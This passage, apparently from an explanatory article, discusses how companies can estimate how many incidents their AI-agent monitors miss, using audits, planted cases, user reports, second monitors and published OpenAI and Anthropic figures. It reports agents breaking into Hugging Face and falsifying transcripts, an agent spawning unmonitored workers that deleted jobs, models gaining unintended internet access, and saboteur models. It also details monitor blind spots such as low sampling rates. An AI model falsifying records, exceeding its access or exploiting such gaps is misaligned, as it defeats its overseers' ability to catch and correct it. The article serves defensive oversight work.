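| First stage alone, 20% budget | 6.9 | 1,998 | 0 |
| First stage at 20%, then strong model | 6.2 | 100 | 2,005 |
| Strong model alone | 9.0 | 500 | 10,000 |

With the same 100 false alarms a day, the two stages together find more than twice as many incidents as the first stage alone, and the strong model processes only a fifth of the traffic.

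The independence assumption matters much more for the false alarms than for the incidents. Depending on how much the errors of the two stages overlap, reviewers would see between 5.9 and 6.9 incidents and between 0 and 500 false alarms. In the worst case, they would see as many false alarms as from the strong model alone and about three fewer incidents.

The company should keep the first stage only if the strong model costs more than about $1.25 per transcript to run. This threshold comes from subtracting the cost of a test from its net benefit, as Vickers and colleagues do. Running the strong model on every transcript would send reviewers 2.8 more thefts a day, each worth $5,000 to catch, and 400 more false alarms, each costing $10. The gain is about $10,000 a day for 7,995 extra transcripts, or about $1.25 per transcript.

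## Estimating missed incidents in deployment

How much the company should spend on a second stage or a lower threshold depends on how many incidents the monitor misses now. Reviewers open only the transcripts that raised an alarm, so they can identify false alarms but can't tell missed incidents from clean transcripts. If they confirm eight incidents in a day, the true number could be eight, ten or thirty.

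A company can estimate how many incidents its monitor missed by auditing unflagged transcripts, planting test cases, collecting reports from staff and users, or running a second monitor. Each method can go wrong differently, and the errors usually make the monitor look better than it is.

### Random audits

In an audit, people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. This requires few assumptions but a lot of reading when incidents are rare.

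On a day with 402 flagged transcripts, 9,598 pass without a flag. Suppose the company reads 1,000 of these and finds no incident. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of unflagged transcripts contain an incident, with 95% confidence. That still allows 29 missed incidents a day, nearly three times the ten that exist. (The 0.3% is a share of unflagged transcripts, so it isn't one minus recall.) If the monitor caught ten incidents that day, the audit shows only that

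recall ≥ 10 ÷ (10 + 29), or 26%.

At 10 minutes per transcript, this weak result takes 167 hours of reading. To bring the limit down to one missed incident a day, the company would have to read about 28,800 unflagged transcripts without finding an incident, which would take 4,800 hours.

Finding a missed incident in an audit doesn't make the estimate much more precise. If the monitor misses two incidents a day, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in five chance of containing at least one of them. Finding one would put the estimate at about ten misses a day, with a 95% interval from less than one to more than 50.

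The limit of 29 a day also depends on the readers recognising every incident they see. If they missed 30% of incidents, as people did when searching for rare tools in pictures of luggage, the limit would rise to 41 a day.

Audits also rely on complete and truthful records, because even a careful reader could pass a falsified transcript as clean. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

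### Sampling by score

Most unflagged transcripts have very low scores, and a monitor that works at all should give many of its missed incidents scores just below the threshold. Reading more of the high-scoring transcripts therefore finds more incidents for the same effort. To keep the estimate fair, the company weights each incident by how unlikely the audit was to find it:

estimated misses = sum, over the incidents found, of 1 ÷ (probability of reading that transcript).

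Suppose the company reads the 500 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores and a random 500 of the other 9,098. Each incident found in the first group adds one to the estimate of missed incidents, and each found in the second adds about 18 (9,098/500). If one of two missed incidents scored just below the threshold, this audit is certain to include it, whereas a purely random audit of 1,000 transcripts would include it only about 10% of the time.

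In a test Anthropic describes, an automated auditing agent found only one of three saboteur models. A person who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two.

Sampling by score does little to find incidents that the monitor gives a low score. If the 500 random transcripts contain no incident, there could still be as many as 54 missed incidents a day among the low-scoring transcripts. The purely random audit had a limit of 29 for all unflagged transcripts, so the company has learned more about near misses at the expense of knowing less about the other transcripts. For example, if an agent plans a theft in a language the monitor can't read, the theft may score no higher than a routine file search. Choosing transcripts by a different model's score helps if that model can recognise the theft.

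### Planted cases

The company can also add transcripts with known incidents to its traffic and count how many the monitor flags. The same transcripts keep reviewers alert.

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted cases, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 87%. Combined with the incidents that reviewers confirm, this gives

estimated misses = confirmed incidents × (1 − recall) ÷ recall.

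With eight confirmed incidents a day, the estimate is two misses, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.3. This range is far more informative than the limit of 29 from reading 1,000 real transcripts. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every incident the monitor flags.

Estimating recall from planted cases assumes that they are as hard to detect as real ones. The interval around the estimate reflects only the number of cases, so a thousand unrealistic ones would give a narrow interval around the wrong value. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested the monitoring of its model training on known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to get a high score without doing the task properly. The monitoring reliably detected about 90% of them, but in a harder version of the test about 40% fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the harder version unrealistic. Recall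 on real cases could be close to either result, or outside the range between them.

The monitor should get the same information in the test as in deployment. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to the agent's reasoning raised the average share of cases caught from 52% to 80%. A test that includes the reasoning would therefore overstate the recall of a monitor that sees only the agent's actions in deployment.

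Even crude planted cases can show whether the monitor is running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flags for eleven months of contractor traffic. Because flags weren't being logged, their absence didn't reveal the fault. An obvious test case sent through the same channel each day would probably have exposed it almost immediately.

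### Reports from people

Staff and users sometimes notice and report incidents independently of the monitor. The share of these incidents that the monitor also flagged is an estimate of its recall, provided that they are no easier for the monitor to detect than the incidents people overlook.

People mostly notice obvious incidents, so that condition rarely holds. Suppose seven of the company's ten daily incidents are obvious and three are subtle, and the monitor catches all seven obvious ones and one subtle one. If users report only obvious incidents, the monitor will have flagged every reported incident, so its recall will appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

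A small number of reports also makes the recall estimate less certain. If users reported three incidents and the monitor had flagged all of them, the company could conclude only that recall is at least 37% for incidents of that kind.

Some incidents are discovered through the damage they cause. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee had set to work on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others, none of them covered by automated monitoring, and staff found out when one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied data from the cluster instead, the incident would have been harder to notice.

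Outside reports can come late. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar concerns incidents in Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic said at the time that the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### A second monitor

A second monitor can find incidents that nobody would report. If it works independently of the first, the overlap between them also gives an estimate of the incidents that both miss. With *a* incidents found by the first monitor, *b* by the second and *c* by both,

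recall of the first ≈ *c* ÷ *b*, and

total incidents ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the company has 300 incidents a month. Its monitor catches 240 of them, and a second monitor catches 150. If their errors are independent, about 120 incidents appear on both lists, and the formulas give the correct recall (80%) and total (300). But if the second monitor catches only incidents that the first also catches, all 150 appear on both lists. The estimated recall is then 100% and the estimated total is 240, which is 60 too few. Two language models trained on similar data may well miss the same incidents. If the second monitor instead catches a larger share of the incidents the first misses than of those the first catches, the estimated recall is too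 low.

Anthropic later searched the contractor traffic with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web. ai.rud.is reports that only 62 didn't come from red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a model for harmful behaviour, and that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those. How far this rules out misuse depends on Sonnet 5's recall on such material.

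A second monitor can also miss incidents if the search leaves out the transcripts that contain them. After its models gained unintended internet access during evaluations, Anthropic searched its records but left out a set of transcripts. It found the omitted set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

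The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but it shows only that recall is at least 47%. Even that assumes the known incidents were no easier to find than others, and they may have been easier, since an earlier search had already found some of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads each transcript offline, after the agent has finished. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor had read tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported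 separately.

The alarm burden was low, at fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts, but these figures barely constrain recall. A count of zero at the highest level could mean that no such incident happened or that the monitor missed them all, and a random audit couldn't determine which at this scale. With 10 million unflagged transcripts, reading 1,000 and finding no incidents would still be consistent with 30,000 missed incidents.

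OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Tarre adds that the monitor scored perfectly on a test where agents try to sabotage code changes, but that OpenAI considers this test easier than deployment in several respects.

OpenAI also said that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. That figure was for internal coding agents, but the agents that later broke into Hugging Face were running in cybersecurity evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning didn't run on those evaluations, so they couldn't have raised an alarm. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

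Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch over 80% of test cases. Its risk report of August 2026 also gives the share of internal traffic that two offline monitors read, as ai.rud.is summarises:

| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
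| Tool calls with a large impact, common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling limits recall no matter how good the monitor is. If an incident consists of five tool calls, each sampled independently at 25%, the monitor has a 76% chance of reading at least one. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is 1%, and a recall of 80% measured on test cases doesn't account for the 99% of incidents in which the monitor reads none of the calls.

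Since the period of the report, Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026.

### Recall over the whole pipeline

An incident that the monitor flags can still get lost before anyone acts on it. At Anthropic, a second stage filters the flags and passes about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a reviewer. It also gives little weight to the agreement between OpenAI's monitoring and staff reports, since employees may catch only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything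 about its offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how well either company's monitoring works.

The report makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Publish the share of model output that is monitored, for each type of deployment.
2. Publish the share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Publish the share of those that reviewers then escalate.
4. Publish the time between an attack and its detection.
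5. Make planted attacks resemble the real attacks that might occur.

The second and third matter most for estimating misses, because together they give recall up to the point where a person decides to act. Applying that figure to all traffic requires the first, and the figure may be far too high without the fifth.

Suppose the company's monitor covers 90% of incidents and flags 80% of those it covers. A second model forwards 90% of the correct alarms to reviewers, who recognise 70% of the incidents they see.

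| Stage | Share that gets through | Incidents left, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 9.0 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 80% | 7.2 |
| Second model forwards it | 90% | 6.5 |
| Reviewer escalates it | 70% | 4.5 |

The company could truthfully advertise a monitor with 80% recall while its staff act on fewer than half of the incidents. Increasing the monitor's recall to 100% would raise the number they act on only to 5.7.

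Multiplying the shares works only if the company measures each one on the cases that reach that stage. Incidents that both the monitor and the second model flag are probably more obvious than average, so reviewers may do better on them than on a fresh set of test cases. It is simpler to plant test cases in the ordinary traffic, before the software decides which transcripts to monitor, and count how many of them the reviewers escalate. If they escalate 45 of 100, the estimated recall of the whole pipeline is 45%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 55%. The reviewers mustn't know which cases are planted, and somebody has to stop them from suspending a real customer over one.

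The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changes a stage. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its pipeline, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking the effect on recall. A filter that removes more false alarms shortens the reviewers' queue, but if it also removes real incidents, reviewers won't see them. Running a stored set of planted cases through the new filter before it goes live would reveal most of these losses without taking reviewer time.
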